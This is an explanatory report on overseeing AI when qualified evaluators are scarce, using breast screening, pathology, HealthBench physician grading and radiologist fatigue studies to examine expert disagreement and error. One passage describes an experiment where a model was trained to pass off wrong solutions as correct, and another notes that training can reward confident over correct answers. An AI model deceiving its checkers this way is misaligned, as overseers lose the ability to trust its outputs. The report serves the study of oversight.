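# Overseeing AI where few experts can judge its work: evidence from medical image reading

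## Why qualified evaluators run short, and how medical images are read

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output and correcting the system where the output is bad. For everyday tasks, it is easy to find people who can tell good output from bad. For a proof in number theory, a medical scan or a security review of a large program, only a few trained people can judge, and they have other work. Medicine has long dealt with this problem when reading medical images. Researchers have measured how often experts miss things, in one case across more than a million patients, and later events often show who was right.

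### How AI development uses human judgement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. Developers then commonly train them further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators, the people who judge AI outputs, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Mistakes that evaluators make regularly therefore end up in the product. If evaluators tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, training rewards confidence. Developers also use evaluators to test finished systems, and these tests have the same weakness.

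Jan Leike, who had worked on overseeing AI at OpenAI, described the problem in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as a yes-or-no question without an answer key. Examples are whether a statement is true, or whether an AI harmed anyone during a long task. At the time, developers could mostly pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expected that to stop working as the tasks got harder.

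Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose outputs are too many or too hard for people to check unaided. In Leike's version, developers train AI systems to help supervise. The idea relies on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, a bug in a program may take hours to find but a minute to confirm once an assistant has pointed to the line.

Testing such a method also requires experts. In a "sandwiching" evaluation, researchers give the assistance to ordinary evaluators and score their answers against those of better-qualified people. Leike pointed out that at some point no better-qualified people are left to hire, so the test can no longer be run.

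### Three kinds of scarcity

Qualified judgement can be scarce because few people have the training, because those people have little time, or because even they cannot judge the work reliably.

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultants at 32%, equal to 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Older figures from the College's *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* still circulate: a 29% shortfall in 2024 and a forecast of 39% by 2029. The College campaigns for more posts and measures the shortfall against its own estimate of what safe care requires, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Head counts also suggest a shortage. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports 10.3 radiologists per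 100,000 people in the UK, against an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Four-fifths of the doctors who lead radiology departments told the College that the shortage harms training, since the people who would teach newcomers are busy reading scans.

Radiologists are also short of time. According to the 2025 census, demand for complex imaging grew by 9% in a year while the workforce grew by 4.3%, which leaves less time per scan. Hospitals buy readings from outside companies, but the Royal College of Radiologists says 90% of radiology leaders worry that these reports need double-checking, and the checking falls to the same overworked staff. Three-quarters of departments now use AI in some form, but among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters see no effect on their workload.

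Mathematicians ran short of time more suddenly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about three hours of computing at the level of the ChatGPT Pro service. Reading the results takes longer. The mathematician Henry Wilton counted at least thirteen problems on the list that he cared about, and wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that going through those proofs would take months. He added that the quality of the write-ups seemed to vary wildly.

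Some of the manuscripts contained errors. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) counted another 14 that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for mathematics at this level. By their count, 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check, which spares people most of the work of establishing correctness. That left more than 200 problems for people to check.

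The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that such a flood will inevitably exceed the "finite supply of human attention". This claim is too strong for checking correctness, given how much computers can now verify. It is harder to dismiss for proofs that computers can't verify, or for the work of understanding any proof. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, see the same imbalance across AI generally, with outputs growing much faster than experts' capacity to review them. They recommend choosing which cases experts see, such as those where the system nearly decided the other way.

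More people and more hours do not help where the best-qualified people get the answer wrong. Mathematicians can take as long as they like over their own papers, and they still publish mistakes. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes how he and colleagues had an AI model search for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. It found what it classed as a major error in roughly 6% of them. The rate was 1.5% among 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation for the drop is that authors had begun to run such checks before posting, but he also allows that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI wrote.

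How the work is written also affects how reliably people can judge it. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. In a small experiment Leike reported, his team trained a model on school mathematics problems and gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. When the training rewarded only correct answers, people became worse at judging the solutions as training went on. When it also rewarded the model for convincing a smaller checking model, and a second model was trained to pass off wrong solutions as right, people became faster and more accurate.

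Each shortage needs its own remedy. More training places add experts after some years, and sorting cases so that experts see only the doubtful ones saves hours. Where experts err even when they have enough time, an organisation needs second opinions, outside evidence or assistance, and it can't tell whether any of these works until it knows how often the experts are wrong. Few professions know their own error rate, though breast screening comes unusually close.

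### How England reads its screening mammograms

Breast screening uses X-ray images called mammograms to look for cancer in women without symptoms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes the English programme in detail. It reports on CO-OPS, a trial run at 46 screening centres between 2012 and 2014. The analysis covered 1,194,147 women.

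The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for breast screening every three years. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast. The screening centre's software groups the cases from one machine on one day into a batch of about 40; the median batch in the trial held 35. A first reader (the medical imaging term for an evaluator) goes through the batch and decides for each woman whether anything looks suspicious enough for further tests. A second reader then goes through the same batch, a practice called double reading. The instructions tell the two to work independently, but the second reader can usually see the first reader's decision in the record. Only 16 of the 46 centres had software that hid this decision.

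The two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of the women. Every centre sent these cases to arbitration, where a third reader made the decision at 13 centres and a group of two or more experts made it at the other 33. The centres then recalled about 4.1% of all the women for more tests. Some of these women had a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of tissue, usually with a needle. The researchers counted a case as cancer only if tissue from a biopsy or an operation tested positive, which happened for 0.88% of the women screened.

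Some cancers are found later, when a woman notices symptoms before her next screening. These are called interval cancers, and each centre reviews its own every month. In 2026, O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, still described the same basic arrangement of two readers and a third who arbitrates.

Of the 360 readers in the trial, 186 were radiologists, 143 were radiographers with advanced training, and 31 were breast clinicians. England had already widened its pool of evaluators beyond one profession, and readers qualified through accreditation and practice. The work is monotonous. With one cancer for every 114 women, a reader could expect to see a cancer once every three or four batches.

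### Sensitivity, specificity and the decision threshold

If 9 of 1,000 women have cancer, the prevalence, or the share of all cases that contain a real problem, is 0.9%. If the readers recall 41 women, 8 with cancer and 33 without, they flag 8 of the 9 real problems and pass 958 of the 991 sound cases. Their sensitivity, the share of real problems that they flag, is then 89%. Their specificity, the share of sound cases that they pass, is 96.7%.

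Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure. These readers are right about 966 women in 1,000, but someone who called every mammogram normal without looking would be right about 991 and find no cancer.

Readers also differ in their decision threshold, which is how much suspicion they need before they flag a case. The middle column below repeats the example. The other two columns are invented to show what could happen if the same readers, with the same skill, became stricter or more lenient about recalls.

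| | Recall only on strong suspicion | The example | Recall on slight suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 20 | 41 | 80 |
| Cancers found, of 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 14 | 33 | 71 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| Specificity | 98.6% | 96.7% | 92.8% |

A reader with higher sensitivity is therefore not necessarily better, and may just be recalling more women. Countries also differ in how readily they recall women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite false-positive recalls for 3.3% of women at each screening round in the UK and 9.3% in the United States. The American women were screened every year rather than every three years, so the gap is not due only to different recall thresholds.

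In the example, we know that 9 women have cancer, but a real programme has to work out the number. UK screening found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 2.9 per 1,000 appeared between rounds. Some of these interval cancers were visible on the mammogram and the readers missed them, while others grew afterwards. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, sensitivity was 8.6 out of 11.5, or 75%. If none does, sensitivity was 100% for cancers that came to light before the next round. The true figure is somewhere in between, and finding it requires looking at the old mammograms again.

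### Reader studies and trials

In a laboratory reader study, researchers ask readers to judge a set of images with known answers. No patient's care depends on the result. The method is cheap, every reader sees the same cases, and researchers can calculate sensitivity and specificity directly. To get enough cancers without showing each reader thousands of normal images, researchers usually include far more cancers than screening would produce, which makes a larger share of flags correct. If half of 1,000 cases contained cancer, readers with the sensitivity and specificity of the example would flag about 444 cancers and 17 cancer-free cases, so 96% of their flags would be right, compared with 8 of 41, or 20%, in the screening example. Readers who know they are being tested may also behave differently.

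A trial in clinical practice changes how real cases are handled and compares the results, ideally after assigning cases to the old and new arrangements at random. CO-OPS was a trial of reading order. Laboratory experiments had suggested that people detect less the longer they search, and records from eight centres led the researchers to expect one extra cancer per 2,000 women if the second reader went through each batch in reverse. The detection rate was 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The outcome was the number of cancers found, because nobody takes biopsies from women whom both readers have passed. Such a trial measures what patients actually get, but researchers need long follow-up to learn much about sensitivity.

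Studies on archived scans fall between the two. The cases and their outcomes are real, but the new reading doesn't affect any patient. O'Hare reports one that tested Google's AI as a second reader on 115,973 scans from 2015–16, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader had and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 London sites, where it recalled more women than the human readers did and more than the study's target. They adjusted its criteria after two weeks, but its recall rate stayed above the human readers' rate.

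Such comparisons are possible because the English programme keeps unusually good records of its experts' work. Readers must judge at least 5,000 cases a year, audit their performance against their peers' and take a yearly test on a set of images. Centres report their recall and detection rates. In CO-OPS, the software stored both readers' decisions for every woman and the results of any follow-up tests. The researchers lost only 789 of about 1.2 million women because of missed appointments, refused tests or missing data.

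The other advantage is that later events often show whether a reading was correct, within weeks through a biopsy or within three years through an interval cancer. This may be the difference between a mammogram and a proof or a chatbot's answer that matters most for oversight. Leike noted that many questions about AI have no such outcome to check against, and that for some, such as whether an AI agent's actions will harm someone, nobody would want to wait for the outcome.

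## Expert disagreement: what it measures and what it leaves open

Most AI outputs never get a definitive check like the one a biopsy provides for a scan. A developer can still give the same output to two experts and compare their answers, which is cheap and needs no answer key. When a question has one right answer, opposite answers mean that one expert is wrong, but experts who agree may both be right or both be wrong. Researchers still often treat agreement as a sign of quality. How much anyone can conclude from it depends on why experts disagree.

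### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from random slips, such as when a reader overlooks a faint shadow she would have noticed on another day. Researchers can detect slips by showing the same reader the same case twice.

Experts also differ in how strict they are (their decision threshold), and these differences last and are easy to confuse with differences in skill. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* compared three radiologists who looked for tuberculosis on chest scans. The one with 22 years of experience caught 83.6% of the tuberculosis cases and correctly cleared 62.8% of the other patients. The one with eight years caught 72.7% and cleared 82.5%. These two may be equally good and differ only in their threshold. The third, with 15 years, did worse than the eight-year colleague on both counts (69.1% and 73.9%),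 which a different threshold can't explain. However, the eight-year colleague caught only two more of the 55 tuberculosis cases.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2023), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied the same question on a much larger scale, using radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia. Hospitals had assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of patients, and lasting differences in how often they diagnosed pneumonia had to come from the radiologists themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in decisions, which economists usually attribute to preferences, meaning here the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. In their model, radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones protect their patients by diagnosing it more readily. Requiring everyone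 to use the same threshold would remove that protection, and in the model better training does more good than uniform guidelines.

Missing information is a third source of disagreement. For example, a user might ask a chatbot about a drug without mentioning that she is pregnant, and two doctors judging the answer might make different assumptions about her. They might agree at once if they knew she was pregnant.

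Finally, some questions have no single right answer. Two psychiatrists can interpret a chatbot's reply to a distressed user the same way and still disagree about whether it should have pressed the user harder to seek help, because they weigh the risks differently.

A disagreement rate alone doesn't separate slips, lasting differences between readers, and disputes over values. More readings help against slips, and training or a common threshold can narrow the lasting differences. Disputes over values end only when someone with the authority to settle them picks an answer.

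### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two readers each recall 50 of the same 1,000 women and disagree about 34 of the 1,000, about as often as readers did in the English trial. Both then recall 33 women, each recalls 17 whom the other passes, and both pass the remaining 933. They agree on 966 women, or 96.6%.

Two readers can agree about most women without any skill if both pass nearly everyone. Suppose each reader recalls 50 of 1,000 women at random. The chance that both recall a given woman is 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance that both pass her is 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree 90.5% of the time on average.

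Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two readers agree in 96.6% of cases, but they would agree in 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.966 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.64. This means the readers achieve 64% of the possible improvement over chance. The lower figure fits the readers' disagreement about which women to recall, since of the 50 whom one reader recalls, the other would send 17 home.

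Kappa can also mislead, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when one answer dominates. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted Danish test questions for language models into two categories. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, yet kappa (in a version for more than two people) was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. These figures imply that more than nine in ten labels fell in the same category, so annotators would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.88 for the same labels. The low kappa is a concern for someone who needs annotators to pick out the rare category, but someone who only needs most labels to be consistent can rely on the 89%.

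For the same reason, a kappa of 0.64 from screening is not comparable with 0.64 from a task where half the cases are positive. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) advises researchers to publish confidence intervals and describe where annotators disagreed, rather than report only a single coefficient.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under strict assumptions, agreement between two experts does reveal how accurate they are. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each expert is right with probability p on every case. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

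agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On these assumptions, experts who agree on only 75% of cases are each right about 85% of the time (p ≈ 0.85).

The formula is of little use in screening because it gives overall accuracy, which is misleading where cancer is rare. Screening readers are also not equally likely to err on every case, since they are wrong about a larger share of women with cancer than of women without it.

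Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A case that is hard for one expert is often hard for the next, and experts in a field learn from the same teachers and textbooks. Let e be the share of cases that each expert gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. They then disagree on 2(e − s) of the cases. Agreement of 75% means disagreement of 25%, so e is 12.5% plus s, whatever s may be. Every row of this table is consistent with 75% agreement:

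| Cases both experts get wrong | Cases each expert gets wrong | Accuracy of each expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 2.1% (independent errors) | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate. Experts who disagree on a quarter of cases that each have one right answer must be wrong at least an eighth of the time on average. They could be wrong far more often and still agree at the same rate.

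Experts can miss the same things. In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, ten physicians read CT scans containing nine cancers that emergency departments had missed, and each physician found between two and four of them. The researchers chose these cases because an earlier doctor had missed the cancer, so the result doesn't measure how physicians perform on ordinary scans. But it suggests that when a scan is hard enough, a colleague's agreement that it looks clear is weak evidence that there is no cancer.

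### Breast biopsies

Even the biopsy that settles whether a mammogram showed cancer has to be interpreted by a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease by examining tissue under a microscope.

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each judged 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy and no time limit. The four possible diagnoses were benign tissue, which is harmless; atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them; and invasive cancer, which has spread into the surrounding tissue. To set a reference standard, three internationally recognised specialists first judged all 240 slides separately, and all three gave the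 same diagnosis on 75% of them. They then discussed the slides they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

The 115 pathologists gave the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. The formula above does not apply to this rate, which measures agreement with a panel rather than between two individuals. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia. On slides that the panel called atypia, pathologists gave a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time.

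To see how much of this disagreement came from slips, researchers needed the same people to judge the same slides again. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), 49 pathologists did so at least nine months after their first reading.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same pathologist, nine months or more apart | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |
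| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |

On atypia, pathologists contradicted themselves 47% of the time and a colleague 57% of the time. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if one pathologist read every slide. Lasting differences between pathologists account for only about ten percentage points.

Clearer criteria may make experts more consistent. Elmore and colleagues gave their participants no standard definitions. By contrast, *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course that taught 751 pathologists to apply numerical cut-offs to a protein on tumour cells. When participants scored the same samples on two days, they repeated their answer 95.9% of the time for one cut-off and 91.4% for the other, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.83. However, some may have remembered the samples, a protein score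 is a simpler judgement than a diagnosis, and a repeated answer can still be wrong.

How much disagreement researchers find also depends on which cases they include. Elmore and colleagues chose many slides with atypia and DCIS. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later calculation from the same readings, adjusted to the mix of diagnoses in ordinary practice. After this adjustment, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses overall, but it would reject 62% of atypia diagnoses, usually in favour of a milder one.

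The pathologists had some sense of when their readings were uncertain. They agreed with the panel in 82% of the readings where they wanted no second opinion and in 63% of those where they wanted one. A hospital could use these doubts to decide which slides need another look, but among the readings where the pathologists wanted no second opinion, it would miss the 18% that differed from the panel's.

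The panel's specialists could also miss things. On one slide that showed mostly DCIS with a tiny spot of invasive cancer, two of the three missed the spot when they worked alone. The group found it only in discussion, so a majority vote on their initial diagnoses would have recorded the wrong one. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. The 75.3% therefore measures how often ordinary pathologists agreed with respected specialists, which is a measure of accuracy only to the extent that the specialists were right.

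### Physicians judging chatbot answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models handle health questions. As part of its design, physicians read a conversation, a model's answer and a written criterion, for example about when to refer someone to emergency care, and mark whether the answer meets the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such marks by 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion.

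The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of the criteria as met, they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is a little under 0.4. If every case had a right answer and errors were independent, each physician would be right about 87% of the time, but neither assumption can be checked with these data.

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in marks comes from. Only 2.4% depended on which physician did the marking, so differences in strictness between physicians played a small part. Dropping the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Another 15.8% of the variation depended on the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% was tied to the individual case.

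They interpret this remainder as noise, meaning slips and what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call pattern noise, where a person reacts in an unusual way to a particular case. This overstates the noise, because the remainder also includes variation that arises when physicians agree that some answers are better than others. As a rough estimate, when two people mark each case, disagreement contributes a variance of about half the disagreement rate, or 0.11 here, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore still makes up around three-fifths of the variation in marks.

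Graders disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine itself was ambiguous. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 13.2% of cases where those physicians saw no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine was ambiguous, and 28.0% where the conversation was vague or left out something relevant. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when information was missing and practically unchanged when the medicine was ambiguous (1.01 times, with a margin from 0.82 to 1.25).

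Physicians in HealthBench did not disagree more about ambiguous medicine, likely because they were judging answers against written criteria rather than answering the medical questions themselves. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer was right to mention the uncertainty. The finding therefore does not show that physicians agree on hard medical questions.

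Borgohain and Mariathas expect only modest gains from better-written test questions, because the uncertainty labels explain just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But the gain could be larger. If filling the gaps lowered the 28.0% disagreement rate to 13.2%, overall disagreement in the labelled cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. Nobody has tested this, and vague conversations may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

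The analysis also casts doubt on saving experts' time by sending them only the cases likely to cause dispute. Given pairs of cases, one disputed and one not, a statistical model that used features such as length and wording identified the disputed case 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A version that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning did no better than chance. For photographs of diabetic eye disease, Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier result of 78%, so disputes over images may be easier to predict than disputes over text.

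In 94% of the HealthBench cases, only two physicians gave a mark, and no physician marked the same case twice. The data therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement would disappear if the same physician marked a case again.

### When experts stay apart after training

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together, then scored eight aspects of every answer from 1 to 5.

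The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 would be perfect, and researchers commonly regard anything below 0.4 as poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight aspects and was 0.269 for all scores together.

The experts' scores differed most on whether an answer was clear about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this aspect, while another gave mostly higher scores and averaged 3.8. In an interview, the stricter one explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear rule consistently, so careless mistakes do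 not explain their disagreement.

For this aspect, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for rating scales, was −0.203. The stricter psychiatrist gave nearly every answer the same score, and a constant gap between two raters is enough to make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as systematic disagreement worse than chance, with one rater scoring high where others scored low, which wrongly suggests that the raters ranked the answers in opposite orders.

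A developer could remove much of this particular gap by deciding whether the reminder is compulsory and saying so in the instructions, but the psychiatrists' reasons for disagreeing would remain. One psychiatrist's first concern was whether anything in the answer could hurt someone, another's was whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third's was whether the answer suited the user's culture. Missing information also contributed, since the third pointed out that nobody knew how isolated the user was or what help was available. The average deviation in scores was largest for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, at about 0.6 points, and smallest for answers about attention deficit disorder, at 0.46.

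Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a developer would need nine psychiatrists per answer to reach 0.75. Even then, the average would depend on the outlooks of the psychiatrists hired, and might not match any one psychiatrist's judgment. The study shows that trained experts can disagree this much, but because the researchers chose these three partly for their different backgrounds, it doesn't show how common such disagreement is.

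Reliability can also be negative when experts give similar scores. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to rate 21 AI-written analyses aimed at finding genes that predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The experts did not know how the AI had produced each analysis. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was −0.15, yet the experts' scores differed by an average of only 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. As Yao and colleagues point out, the analyses were so similar in quality that small differences between the experts outweighed the differences between the analyses.

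The low reliability was still a serious problem for Yao and colleagues, who wanted to know whether AI systems do better with access to a package of research instructions and tools from the researchers' own company. The package was associated with a gain of 0.39 points, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.90. That gain is smaller than the typical gap between the two experts, and the researchers present it only as a reason for larger studies.

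### Does disagreement limit what oversight can achieve?

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between human annotators is roughly the upper limit on how well a program can do the same task. Borgohain and Mariathas also describe a structural ceiling, noting that HealthBench's model grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

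A flawless system scored against imperfect human answers will fall short of 100%, but its score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. For example, if two experts are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, they agree with each other on 75% of cases, while a flawless system would agree with each of them on 85%.

Programs have also scored above the usual rate of expert agreement when one team labeled all the data. Experts who classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal typically agree 82% to 88% of the time. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that this range did not limit scores on a widely used collection of recordings, because one team had supplied all the labels and a program could learn that team's habits. On another collection, where the researchers expected the usual limit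 to hold, their programs approached the top of the human range. A high score on the first collection therefore shows that a program can reproduce one team's labels, which is useful only if those labels are correct.

How much expert disagreement limits oversight depends on its source. Independent mistakes set no firm limit, because adding experts makes the majority more accurate. If experts are each right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%, so the obstacle is the cost of more experts. An organisation can measure differences in evaluators' strictness by giving them the same cases, and it can often supply facts they lack. When experts disagree about values, adding more of them will not produce a right answer, but the organisation can still block the outputs they all reject and decide openly what to do with the rest.

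Adding similar experts does not remove errors they share. If everyone in a field overlooks the same kind of flaw in 10% of cases, a majority vote will be wrong on those cases however many people take part. Shared errors also do not show up in the disagreement rate. One of the three specialists noticed the tiny spot of invasive cancer on the biopsy slide. If that specialist had missed it too, the panel would have been unanimous, and the wrong diagnosis would have gone into the reference standard without any discussion.

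## Fatigue, lapses of vigilance and rarely occurring errors

Two specialists can miss the same tiny tumour because both have been awake all night, or because they haven't seen a cancer for hours and don't expect one. Such errors depend on working conditions, which an organisation can change without hiring better experts, once it knows which condition is causing them.

Fatigue builds up over a shift or a night without sleep. The vigilance decrement is a drop in detection as a person continues a single task, sometimes within half an hour. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and it can affect even a fully rested person. A screening reader near the end of a long batch may be affected by all three at once.

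### Lost skill or a higher threshold

A reader who catches fewer cancers late in the day may have become worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. She may also have raised her decision threshold, in which case she raises fewer false alarms too. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these explanations, assumes that every case produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Cases with cancer produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, and she flags whatever exceeds her threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between their averages measures her skill:

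d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cancer-free cases a reader wrongly flags. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 2. If she raises her threshold by one standard deviation, her d' is still 2, but her false alarms drop to about 2% and her hits to 50%, which means she misses half the cancers.

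Many studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like d', AUC is meant to measure skill regardless of the reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal.

### Long days and night shifts

Radiologists often do slightly worse in laboratory tests after a day's work. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before and once after a day's reading. The AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852. *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar loss when 44 readers searched CT scans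 for lung nodules. According to a review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), *Fatigue in radiology*, only the trainees got worse in that experiment, from 79% to 75%. The review also describes a third test, in which 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as a matched group who had not (AUCs of 0.945 and 0.944).

A night shift seems to reduce accuracy more than a day's work does. *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018) tested 12 radiologists, seven of them trainees, on 20 bone X-rays. Their average AUC was 0.926 in the "not fatigued" session and 0.806 after a night shift. The "not fatigued" session was at 4 pm, near the end of a normal working day, so the study compares a night's work with a day's work rather than with rest.

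The radiologists found 124 of 180 fractures in the afternoon and 108 after the night shift, while their false alarms rose from 4 to 7 out of 60. These counts give a d' of about 2.0 in the afternoon and 1.4 after the night shift. A higher threshold for reporting a fracture would have reduced false alarms, so it can't explain the result, although this inference rests on only 11 false alarms. The radiologists did worse when tired even though they spent longer on each case, an average of 36 seconds instead of 25.

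Clinical records also show more errors at night. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 radiologists in specialist training at the Mayo Clinic read outside normal hours. Senior colleagues reviewed the scans within ten hours and found errors that mattered for the patient's care in 2.0% of daytime readings and 3.0% of those at night. Yee (2020), in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, reports error rates of 1.1% in the morning, 2.6% in the afternoon, 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. The afternoon and evening rates were similar, so hours already worked may matter as much as whether it is night. However, the daytime figures are based on 44 errors, and patients scanned at night may be harder to diagnose.

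Accuracy may suffer most on difficult examinations. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.9 million readings by a US company that interprets scans remotely. For advanced examinations, the company's report had a major discrepancy with the hospital's final report in 0.15% of cases by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common examinations, the raw rates were almost the same (0.13%, 0.13% and 0.14%), but statistical adjustment produced a much larger daytime advantage.

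*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, a study also led by Hanna, found 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Some difference is expected because busy shifts offer more chances for a discrepancy. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with a discrepancy would be the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean, or 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, which is about 121. The observed 119 therefore gives no sign that a heavy load raised the discrepancy rate per examination. Discrepancies peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, which is better evidence of fatigue, provided that radiologists were not also reading more examinations in those hours.

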